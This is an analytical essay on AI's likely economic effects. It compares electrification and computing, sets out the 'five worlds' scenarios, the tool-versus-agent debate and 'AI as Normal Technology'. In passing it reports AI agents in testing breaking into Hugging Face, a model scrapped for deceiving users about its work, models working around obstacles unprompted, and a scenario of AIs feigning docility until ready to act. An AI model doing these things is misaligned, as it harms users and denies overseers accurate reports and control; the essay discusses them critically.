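The last step was "unit drive", a separate motor on every machine. A machine could stand anywhere a wire could reach, so factories could arrange their machines in the order the work required. They also no longer needed several storeys packed around an engine, or walls strong enough to hold up heavy shafts. David and Wright (1999) write in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that materials moved faster through single-storey buildings, and that managers could alter one department without stopping the others. Factories also saved some energy, but the larger gain came from the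 new layout.

Devine's figures show electricity's share of the power that drove factory machinery, and how productivity changed over the same decades.

| Year | Electricity's share | Steam's share | Output per hour, change over the previous decade | Output per unit of capital, change over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | +27% | −23% |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | +15% | −10% |
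| 1909 | 25% | 65% | +14% | −15% |
| 1919 | 53% | 39% | +12% | −18% |
| 1929 | 78% | 16% | +72% | +52% |

Electricity's share rose fastest between 1909 and 1919, but output per hour grew more slowly in that decade than in any of the others. Productivity growth surged in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, and David found that the surge was closely associated with unit drive. The amount of electricity in use was therefore a poor guide to its benefits, and the number of companies using AI could be a poor guide to the benefits of AI.

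Owners had good reasons to wait. Many had steam-driven factories that still worked, and scrapping them early would have lost money. David and Wright add that the price of electricity from utilities fell substantially only after 1914 to 1917. Some owners may have wanted to switch but couldn't. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, finds large productivity gains from electrifying and points to finance and infrastructure to explain why many factories still didn't electrify.

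Other changes also contributed to the productivity surge that came with electrification. The end of mass immigration from Europe made labour scarce, and by the early 1920s hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years before. Employers hired more selectively and tried harder to keep their workers. Henry Ford's assembly line was spreading at the same time. David and Wright find that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause, but they attribute the surge to both new technology and a changed labour market. Forecasts that AI will follow the same path therefore rely on a single surge, and electricity can't be credited with all of it.

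David thought computers were likely, though not guaranteed, to bring a strong recovery in productivity growth once firms had reorganised. Growth in American output per hour did rise, from 1.5% a year in the early 1990s to 2.4% between 1996 and 2001. The analogy with electricity held for the delay, but it was too optimistic about what would follow. The computer surge faded within about ten years, while the surge of the 1920s began an era of fast growth that lasted into the 1970s.

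Electricity's slow start can explain why the gains from AI haven't appeared yet, but it gives no reason to think they will, because a technology that never produces gains would also have poor early statistics.

### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may come from how statisticians measure output. To use a new general-purpose technology well, a firm has to retrain people, redesign jobs and rebuild its procedures. This work has lasting value, as a new machine does, but national accounts mostly don't count it as investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show that official figures therefore understate productivity growth in the technology's early years and overstate it later.

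Suppose a company has 100 workers who produce goods worth $10 million a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the company's work around AI. Then they return to their old jobs, and the new process raises output by 15%.

| | Before | During the redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Goods produced | $10m a year | $9m a year | $11.5m a year |
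| Measured output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $115,000 |
| Output per worker, counting the redesign | $100,000 | $100,000 | $115,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 28%, in a rough J shape. If the redesign is counted as output, valued at its cost, productivity never falls and later rises by only 15%. Even 15% overstates the gain in TFP, because the company has invested $2 million in its new process. If that investment earns 15% a year, $0.3 million of the extra $1.5 million is the return on it.

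Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that American TFP in 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure once hidden investment related to computers and software is counted. But this explains only part of the slowdown in productivity growth. Their 2018 working paper puts the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004, so over the next thirteen years it added only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, while productivity growth had slowed by more than one point. For AI, they found effects that were "small but growing", though that was four years before ChatGPT.

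Comparisons between firms provide better evidence that reorganisation matters. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, by the economist Tim Harford, describes research by Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt on companies that bought computers. Many got little from them, while others did very well, depending on whether they had reorganised.

### How much growth each precedent implies

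Electrification left the 2% trend in American income per person unchanged, and productivity growth was just as steady. On a measure that adjusts for the quality of labour and capital, David reports that total factor productivity (TFP) grew about 1.4% a year both from 1890 to 1929 and from 1929 to 1966. During the 1920s, TFP rose 76% in manufacturing, but only 22% in the private economy as a whole and 14% in farming. So if AI is as big as electricity, the natural forecast is that income per person will keep growing at 2% a year.

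The Industrial Revolution raised the trend rate of growth. In Allen's figures, growth in British output per worker rose from 0.26% a year before 1800 to 1.12% after 1830. A forecaster could apply this to AI as an increase of about 0.9 percentage points or as a more than fourfold increase. Adding 0.9 points to today's 2% growth would make people about 17 times richer after a century, while multiplying 2% by four would make them about 2,200 times richer. We can't tell from the history which is the better guide.

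### AI's first four years

Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, productivity statistics have not yet shown a surge or an obvious dip of the kind the J-curve predicts. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is roughly the average since the late 1940s, above the 1.4% a year of 1974 to 1990 but below the 2.4% of the computer boom.

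A surge in output per hour could also come mostly from building AI, as the computer boom came mostly from building computers. In the figures Crafts reproduces for 1996 to 2001, investment in computers, software and telecoms equipment and greater efficiency in making them contributed about 1.8 of the 2.4 percentage points of annual growth. TFP growth in the rest of the economy contributed less than it had in the early 1990s.

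If AI follows electricity's timetable, four years is far too soon to expect much. Four years after Edison opened his first power stations in 1881, efficient motors of more than one horsepower had only just come on the market. But the delays seem to be getting shorter. Steam took about 80 years to have its main effect and electricity about 40, while computers and related technology added 0.7 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, more than steam ever added in Britain. AI also runs on computers and networks that most firms already own, so they don't have to wait for old factories to wear out before adopting it. Jobs, contracts and laws still have to change, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite electrification in arguing that this will take decades.

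AI already looks like a general-purpose technology in that it is improving quickly and has many uses. It is too early to judge how many further inventions it will prompt, because that depends on what other people build around it, as factory designers did around the electric motor. Calling AI a general-purpose technology also wouldn't tell us how large the gains will be. The economists Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw include lasers in their list of such technologies, and David and Wright worry that lists like this have grown so long that they may count more revolutions than there have been.

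### Machines that do the inventing

The biggest difference between AI and the earlier machines is that steam engines and electric motors couldn't improve themselves or work out how they could best be used. People had to invent the better boilers that made high-pressure steam practical and think of the single-storey factory, and the time this took was much of the delay in both cases. If AI can do a large part of such work, its own delay could be much shorter, and new ideas might arrive faster across the whole economy. Theories of explosive growth start from this possibility.

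Conversable Economist quotes Jones as observing that many inventions of the past 150 years also automated some of the work of research, for example through better scientific instruments, without speeding up growth. Computers took over calculations that once occupied rooms full of assistants, but researchers still had to choose the problem and judge the result. AI has begun to do more than calculate in mathematics, but not yet in designing experiments. Redesigning a factory is more like designing an experiment than doing mathematics, because an owner could find out whether a new layout was better only by building it.

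## The Futurama scenario: a technological revolution in which AI stays a tool

In the Futurama scenario, people still decide what to use AI for even after it outperforms human experts, just as they always did with steam engines and electric motors, however much those machines changed work. The scenario comes from *Five Worlds of AI*, an April 2023 blog post by the theoretical computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak. AI has since gained most of the abilities they imagined, but their premise that it remains a tool now looks much less secure.

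### Two questions and five worlds

Aaronson and Barak borrowed their format from a 1995 paper by Russell Impagliazzo, who described five possible worlds that differ in how hard certain mathematical problems are. Only one of Impagliazzo's worlds can be real, because the difficulty of those problems is a mathematical fact, whether or not anyone knows it. The future of AI also depends on laws and choices, so Aaronson and Barak allow for mixtures of their worlds and for moving from one to another.

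They sort the worlds with two questions. Does AI fizzle, meaning that progress runs out fairly soon? If it doesn't, does civilisation continue in a form that people today would recognise? Either answer to the second question allows a good world and a bad one.

| World | Does AI fizzle? | Does civilisation recognisably continue? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | Yes | Yes | AI raises productivity somewhat but disappoints, as nuclear power did. |
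| Futurama | No | Yes | AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, and most people gain from it. |
| AI-Dystopia | No | Yes | A revolution of the same size brings mass surveillance and job losses, and enriches a tiny elite. |
| Singularia | No | No | AIs that improve themselves become like a new species and give humans unlimited abundance. |
| Paperclipalypse | No | No | Similar AIs cause human extinction, out of hostility or indifference. |

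Aaronson and Barak gave the worlds no probabilities, though forecasters have since tried to estimate them. The scheme also has a weakness as a guide to action, because it sorts futures by how they end. Two histories that differ by a single election or company decision could end in different worlds. In one version of Paperclipalypse, the AIs pretend to be docile tools until they are ready to act, so people in the early years could easily mistake it for Futurama.

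### Life in Futurama

In this scenario, AI does many of the tasks that human experts do at a small fraction of the cost, and does some of them better than any person. It passes the Turing test, proves hard theorems, and produces entertainment as well as deepfakes. People get used to this, as they got used to computers that beat them at chess. Most feel no more inferior to an AI than to a car that is faster than they are, and only "a few fringe thinkers" treat AI as sentient.

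People use AI for good and ill, but Aaronson and Barak expect a large benefit overall. AI helps reduce poverty and gives more people access to food, healthcare, education and economic opportunity. They don't explain how the gains reach the poor. Cheap expertise is the most obvious route, since a village that can't attract a doctor could still get a good diagnosis. The village would also need medicine and someone to give it, which AI would not supply directly.

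AI systems still cause harm in Futurama, but the vast majority of failures come from human negligence or malice. For the most complex systems, Aaronson and Barak recommend an "operating envelope", a set of limits that would contain the damage even if the system behaved like an adversary. For example, a bank might cap the amount an AI can transfer in a day, to limit its losses before someone notices a problem.

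They compare regulation to the rules for drugs, which companies must test before selling widely. They would also delay the release of some systems. But they would mostly protect the public from criminals by strengthening defences, such as AI that hardens computers against hackers, and would leave ordinary people free to use the technology, much as democracies do with cryptography.

### The same technology in AI-Dystopia

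Aaronson and Barak give AI-Dystopia similar technical assumptions to Futurama because a tool's abilities don't determine who owns it, who receives the income or what the owner uses it for. If AI does most expert work cheaply, the savings may go to patients and clients as lower prices, or to a few companies as profit while the experts lose their jobs. Aaronson and Barak add that people could disagree about which of the two worlds they were in, just as people already disagree about whether today's economy is a triumph over poverty or a story of rising inequality.

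Governments have always needed soldiers, police and clerks to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse or quietly fail to comply. Aaronson and Barak call this a central protection against oppression, and machines that always obey would remove it. Keeping AI under human control prevents Singularia and Paperclipalypse, but it does not prevent AI-Dystopia and, by removing that protection, may make it easier to bring about.

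For that reason, they want antitrust and open-science rules that stop a few companies or governments from taking all the power. Such rules would have to come early, because a government that no longer needs its citizens' cooperation has little reason to give power back.

### What has come true since 2023

The ability to prove hard theorems has arrived most clearly. In April 2023 the best language models still made mistakes in arithmetic. Alpöge and Claude have now proved the Riemann hypothesis, which was one of the hardest open problems. AI has also passed a standard form of the Turing test. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, judges chatted with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Convincing deepfakes are now common too.

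AI can do only part of the expert work that Aaronson and Barak described. The leading models still fall well short of human professionals on freelance projects and in Epoch AI's everyday work. A model's attempt may cost very little, but someone still has to find the errors. AI also hasn't yet had a large visible effect on world poverty, though the history of electricity suggests that it is early to expect one.

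The social predictions have done worse. Aaronson and Barak thought that people would probably come to see AI as less human over time, as happened with computers. For now, companies are encouraging people to see it as more human. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* depicts the company's personal assistants, called Dots, as fuzzy coloured characters. Concern about AI sentience has also become more mainstream, and in 2024 Anthropic hired a researcher to work on the welfare of its models. The novelty may still wear off, since newspapers called the first computers "electronic brains" for years before that view faded.

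It is harder to say whether most harm still comes from human negligence or malice. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. After almost any failure of this kind, investigators can find a person who should have set tighter limits. If that always counts as negligence, the prediction can't be wrong. A more useful test is whether people intended or foresaw what the system did, and by that test AI has started to cause a kind of harm that ordinary tools don't.

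### Tools as the natural course of development

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen traces the phrase "tool AI" to a 2011 discussion by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can take or ignore. An agent could make the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the action, and so could build even a very capable AI as a tool.

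The engineer Eric Drexler made the fullest case that AI would develop this way without anyone forcing it to. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, called his model "comprehensive AI services". A set of slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, gives the reasoning in brief:

- AI systems come from research and development, and what they do is perform tasks.
- Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can increasingly automate it.
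- AI then speeds up the creation of better AI, without any single system rewriting itself.
- The result is a growing range of services, including the service of developing new ones.

In this model, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection of services, much as a city can provide almost anything although no single resident can do everything. Companies would still sell agents, but as one product among many, and progress wouldn't depend on them. Drexler also argued that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. For example, a shipping company might automate every delivery to keep up with its rivals but still let its directors decide which countries to serve, because doing so would lose almost no time.

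In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler expected developers to build broad abilities by combining many narrow systems. But a single language model can translate, write software and plan a journey. When he reviewed the report four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his model still fitted reality "quite well", although the technology had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". His model does seem to describe how companies sell AI. But when one system has all the skills, a company can turn it into an agent by connecting it to a customer's accounts, so turning a tool into an agent is much easier than Drexler supposed. He may also have underestimated the demand for agents, since someone who wants to be rich and doesn't much mind how would pay a lot for an AI that earned money without supervision.

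### Tools by choice

Anthony Aguirre doesn't expect AI to remain a tool unless governments insist on it. He is a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments forbid AI that combines high autonomy, generality and capability, and allow most other AI. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he counts a system as a tool if it lacks at least one of the three. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is capable but narrow. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. This definition is looser than Karnofsky's, since it includes a bot that places bids without asking anyone.

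Aguirre wants autonomous systems to come with guarantees that limit what they can do. Each guarantee would include a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. Ideally the reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. AI can help here, since it has become far better at writing long proofs that a computer can check. The harder part is probably defining "can always shut it down" mathematically for a system that works across the internet.

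He argues that people would lose surprisingly little by stopping at tools, since scientists with good tools could make most of the same discoveries. Curing all diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but humanity could wait until more powerful AI was safe, and almost everyone would still benefit. He reaches this last conclusion too quickly, because about 60 million people die each year, and a ten-year delay would come too late for some 600 million people. The delay may still be worth it, but that depends on how likely the more powerful AI is to cause a catastrophe and on how much of the medical progress could come from tools alone.

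Aguirre also expects tools to bring serious problems, including help for people who want to make chemical weapons, addictive content tailored to each viewer, and huge job losses over a period of years. He thinks institutions can probably manage these problems if the tools stay about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. The leading models have since become more powerful, with METR's time horizon for them rising from about an hour to about a working week.

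He disagrees with Aaronson and Barak, who want open science in order to spread power. He would restrict the release of powerful models because users can strip out the safeguards. He suggests spreading the gains through public ownership of large stakes in AI companies and payments to the people whose data trained the models. Both sides have a point, and a policy that reduces the risk of misuse may well raise the risk of AI-Dystopia.

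The Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit that Drexler co-founded, has published a tool-AI scenario set in 2035. *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents it as a starting point for criticism, not a prediction. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the scenario after interviewing experts, including Aguirre, so it doesn't give his view much independent support. In the scenario, public funds own shares in AI infrastructure and fleets of robots, and pay dividends to citizens. Nearly all the experts preferred a future of this kind, at least in the near term. But in the Foresight Institute's online forum discussion of the project, one of its makers said that people saw tool AI as a "mostly interim" solution. A commenter there had polled users of the same forum on banning agents, apparently permanently, and only one of 39 voted for it.

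Limits on AI's autonomy could also slow economic growth. In June 2026 the British government published GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which sets out five scenarios for testing policy. In the "slow burn" scenario, people use AI widely, but legal, social and safety constraints limit its autonomy and the economy gains very little, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. AI in that scenario also remains worse than people at some key mental tasks, so the constraints may not be the reason the gains are small. Still, anyone who expects both tight human control and an industrial revolution has to explain why the control wouldn't slow growth.

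### Why agents may outcompete tools

Gwern argues that it would. Suppose a task takes an expert ten hours. If an AI does it in six minutes and the expert spends an hour checking the result, the work goes about nine times as fast. A better AI that needs only 36 seconds hardly changes the total, because the hour of checking remains. Without the check, the same improvement would raise the speed-up from 100 times to 1,000 times. The human check limits how fast the work can go, so a company gives up more by keeping it as the AI gets better.

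At some point the human may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, Gwern reports, games were increasingly decided by the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But harm is unusually easy to detect in chess, because every game has a result, and players soon learned that they were doing harm. A hospital or a ministry has no such clear result, so it could take far longer to find out whether its human checkers help, and it would be reasonable to keep them until it knew.

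Gwern also argues, more originally, that agents will be more intelligent than tools as well as faster, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. For example, a medical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a trial of fixed size would. Since an agent can always choose only to give advice, a good enough agent should never do worse than a tool.

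This seems correct, but it is less of a problem for Futurama than it appears. Most of the actions in Gwern's examples happen while the system is learning or working out an answer. A model that decides which papers to read and then gives a doctor its recommendation is an agent in Gwern's sense. But it is still a tool in the sense that matters for Futurama, because the doctor decides what to do with the recommendation. The argument about intelligence shows that AI needs freedom to investigate, which is much less than freedom to spend money or send messages.

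Developers may also be unable to build a capable AI that remains a tool, even if they want to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training an AI to be more effective also makes it more driven, and cites cases in which models worked around obstacles without being told to. If so, an AI designed with Karnofsky's separation between calculating and acting would not reliably keep to it in practice.

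### Personal agents in 2026

Technology companies spent the autumn of 2026 selling AI agents to the public. Meta launched one called Muse in the United States on September 8. Muse can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its user, according to *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026). CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half. OpenAI introduced agents called Dots for its higher-paying customers at the end of September, and extended them to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide in December.

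The companies' financial incentives fit Gwern's economic argument. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's apps do (Bell 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). Muse is free, and Meta plans to take a cut of the transactions, so Meta would earn more when people let Muse act for them than when they only ask it for advice.

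Ten million accounts is still under 3% of the population of the two countries, and some of those people surely tried Muse once and stopped. Users also keep some control. A Dot may notice that the price of a television its owner bought has dropped by $300, but OpenAI says the Dot will start the refund request only once the owner approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that purchases within ChatGPT also need the user's approval. OpenAI has therefore restored, for purchases, the approval step that Karnofsky thought defined a tool.

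Approval protects people only if they know what they are approving. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that OpenAI had just scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Encouragingly, OpenAI caught the problem before release. But an owner who approves based on a false summary isn't really directing the AI, and Gwern notes that people check a system less as they come to trust it more.

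### Agents under human direction

Aaronson and Barak's description of Futurama doesn't require people to approve everything that AI does. If it did, the scenario would already have failed, and their operating envelope would make little sense for a system that never acted without permission. On a more generous reading, AI stays a tool as long as people choose its goals, can find out what it has done and can stop it. A company director can direct the company without approving every email that the staff send. Drexler likewise distinguished between taking part in a process, guiding it and monitoring it, and argued that guidance and monitoring need not slow it down. Agents could fit into Futurama on these terms, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect such supervision to become a large part of human work.

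The law could also favour tools. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but argues that the pressure to adopt them will always remain. Aviation shows that regulation can delay full automation for a long time. Autopilots have done most of the flying on airliners for decades, yet regulators still require two pilots on large passenger aircraft. Lift operators, by contrast, were eventually replaced. Automatic lifts were available early in the twentieth century, but building owners kept employing operators for decades, until passengers trusted the buttons.

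If companies were liable for damage done by the agents they use, they would keep people in charge wherever agents are unreliable, but they would also replace people in any job where agents cause less damage than people do.

International competition is harder to deal with, because one country's laws don't bind its rivals. Aguirre replies that a race to build uncontrollable AI isn't worth winning, since the winner would lose control too. That is a good reason for governments to agree on limits, but they would have to believe the AI would be uncontrollable and trust one another to comply.

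Any limits would also have to last. If there is a 10% chance each decade that a major power abandons them, they have about a 35% chance of lasting a century and about a 12% chance of lasting two. Most of the Foresight Institute's experts saw tool AI as an interim arrangement, which was probably realistic. The Futurama scenario is more plausible for a period of several decades than for the next two centuries.

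## AI as Normal Technology: change over decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect people to keep control of AI without the drastic limits that Aguirre proposes. They made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they expect it, like electricity and the internet, to be important but to change the world only as fast as people can reorganise their work and laws around it, which took decades with earlier technologies. They describe this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

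### Four stages and their speed limits

People who say that AI is advancing quickly usually mean that researchers are inventing better methods, such as large language models. Narayanan and Kapoor separate this from three later stages. Companies have to build products from the methods, people have to start using the products, and organisations and laws have to adapt before the largest gains arrive. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure and limits on speed.

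| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks (standard tests) | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Capable systems are often unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
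| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Firms, laws and norms have to change |

The limit on methods matters least to the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI researchers herd around popular ideas, as when they neglected neural networks for decades, but they would expect AI's effects to come slowly even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. For example, if a new ability takes two years to invent and twenty to spread, inventing it ten times faster cuts the total from 22 years to just over 20.

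AI products take longer to develop when they can't be tested safely. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data, but the process took over two decades because crashes are dangerous. Making an AI system reliable is also harder than making it capable. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a fifty-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Much of what an organisation's employees know has never been written down, so developers may have to learn it afresh in every industry, or even every firm.

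Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey on early adoption, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. This use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours and raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those figures imply a gain of about 25% during the hours when people used AI, so the overall gain was small because those hours were few.

People adopt new methods even more slowly where mistakes can ruin lives. The two authors had earlier examined about 50 uses of machine learning in decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Adaptation can take longest, as it did when factory owners had to redesign their buildings around electric motors.

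### Medical diagnosis through the four stages

The AI method for reading medical scans is about ten years old. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan points out that forecasters expect radiology to keep growing for decades. The reason doesn't seem to be that radiologists still beat AI at any known skill.

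Turning a method into a working product can go badly wrong. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting diagnoses doctors had already made.

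Doctors have started to use AI, but mostly for safer tasks. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in September 2025, discusses a survey by the American Medical Association in which a majority of doctors said they used AI, including those who used it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Even transcription has caused trouble, because, as the Mozilla Foundation notes, the software sometimes adds things nobody said.

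Adaptation has barely begun. Even if AI could read scans reliably by itself, a hospital would still need a regulator to approve it, an insurer to pay for a reading that no doctor had signed, and someone to accept liability for a missed tumour. The hospital would also have to reorganise care to benefit much. If a patient waits three weeks for a scan and two days for the report, an instant report shortens the total wait by less than a tenth.

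Radiology supports the argument better than sepsis does. The sepsis tool failed because of a design error that a better AI might have caught, whereas in radiology AI already seems capable enough but has not replaced the doctors.

### Intelligence, power and human work

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think intelligence alone would let an AI overcome these limits. They argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and more knowledge. AI adds to those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI.

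People can no longer improve on a computer's moves in chess, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like this, because few depend on very fast calculation. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be and good teams are already near that limit. They further predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. This last prediction is hard to score. For example, an AI that raised more money for charity than any human would not refute it, since people often give willingly.

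The comparison with AI-assisted people is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a person using an AI could keep up with the same AI working alone but do the job no better, and an employer would then have no reason to pay them.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. For control, they have in mind methods that engineers already use, such as audits, automatic shut-offs, and giving a system access only to what its task requires. They reject having people approve every action, for much the same reasons as Gwern. Some jobs already include a lot of work that would survive automation. Truck drivers, for example, inspect and repair the truck, secure the load, deal with customers and fill in paperwork, and most of this is harder to automate than driving on a motorway.

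In an interview quoted by Kling (2026) in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, Narayanan said that AI would do any task that people can specify precisely. People would keep the work that nobody can specify in advance, including deciding what to do next. He thinks they will be reluctant to hand this over because of "unknown unknowns".

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge of AI mainly because of market forces, since badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Their best evidence is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and shut down. But a car crash is public, and it is usually clear whose car caused it. Companies have much less reason to prevent harm that appears years later or falls on strangers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and want regulation to make companies pay for such harm, as it eventually did in meatpacking and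 mining.

### What the authors do not claim

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with AI far more advanced than that of 2025, and they accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing indefinitely. They also call AI transformative. *AI as Normal Technology* compares it with electricity, while Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to AI researchers, puts it "on the scale of the industrial revolution". Those are very different precedents for economic growth, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't choose between them or forecast a growth rate.

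"AI as Normal Technology" also makes no forecast beyond the next few decades. It argues that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. This is sensible, but it means the paper can't settle what life will be like in 2126. Slow diffusion delays a technology's effects without necessarily making them smaller. If today's AI took forty years to have its full effect, as electricity did, that effect would arrive in the 2060s, early enough to matter a great deal to any forecast for the next century.

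"AI as Normal Technology" is optimistic mostly about human control of AI. It expects AI to bring the same problems that earlier technologies brought under capitalism, such as inequality, and it leaves military AI out of the analysis.

### How fast AI is spreading

Many people object that AI has already spread faster than any earlier technology. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), from the company that sells Claude, 40% of American employees use AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. The report estimates that the internet took around five years to reach the adoption that AI reached in two.

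Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how much they use it and for what. ChatGPT's first users were often just curious, and it took roughly another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. The figure of 40% of employees has the same weakness. The Gallup poll behind it counted anyone who used AI at work at least a few times a year, and only 8% used it daily.

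But the thinking models also show that redesigning a product can remove some delays in adoption in a day. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to think, and the guide reports that use of thinking models rose dramatically. Most people had probably never decided against these models and just hadn't selected them from a menu.

The authors first attributed the sense that AI is spreading so fast to bias, since people tend to see whatever change they are living through as the biggest. They now think it has a real cause. People who came to the internet in the 1990s waited for computers to get cheaper and learned gradually, often at work or at a friend's house. New AI abilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. The authors think this has probably made diffusion "slightly faster".

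### AI that installs itself

Unlike earlier machines, AI might help with its own adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the argument that advanced systems could adapt to each organisation, solve their own deployment problems and learn on the job. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, mentions that an AI which became superhuman at programming might acquire general skills along the way, and then need much less practice in other fields.

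Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI, so improving its design can't remove them. This is convincing for the limits imposed by laws, liability and experiments on people. An AI could write an excellent application to a medical regulator, but patients in a clinical trial would still need time to recover or fall ill.

The reply is weaker when the obstacle is unwritten knowledge. An agent that read a firm's emails and watched its staff at work could learn much of what nobody had written down, if the firm allowed it. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, suggests that developers could pay people to record themselves doing a job and train the next model on the recordings. New companies can also avoid the problem, because they have no old routines to change and can organise around AI from the start. AI will therefore probably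 spread much faster in software and office work than in hospitals and courts.

Faster work doesn't always produce more of what people want, either. If lawyers on both sides of a dispute can draft documents twice as quickly, they may file twice as many, and neither client gains anything. The guide describes such arms races in legal services and scientific research.

### Whether "normal" is the right word

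*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI will gradually become able to replace people in much of what they do. Narayanan himself takes seriously the possibility of AI that automates most cognitive labour, according to the abstract of his May 2026 talk, *Adapting to the Transformation of Knowledge Work* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026).

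The authors write in the guide that "AI as Technology" would have been a more accurate name, but that it would not have signalled their disagreement with people who expect superintelligence. Their main claim is about how any technology comes to affect society, and they admit that many readers find it almost tautological. This makes their view hard to refute, because nearly any change that takes long enough would fit it.

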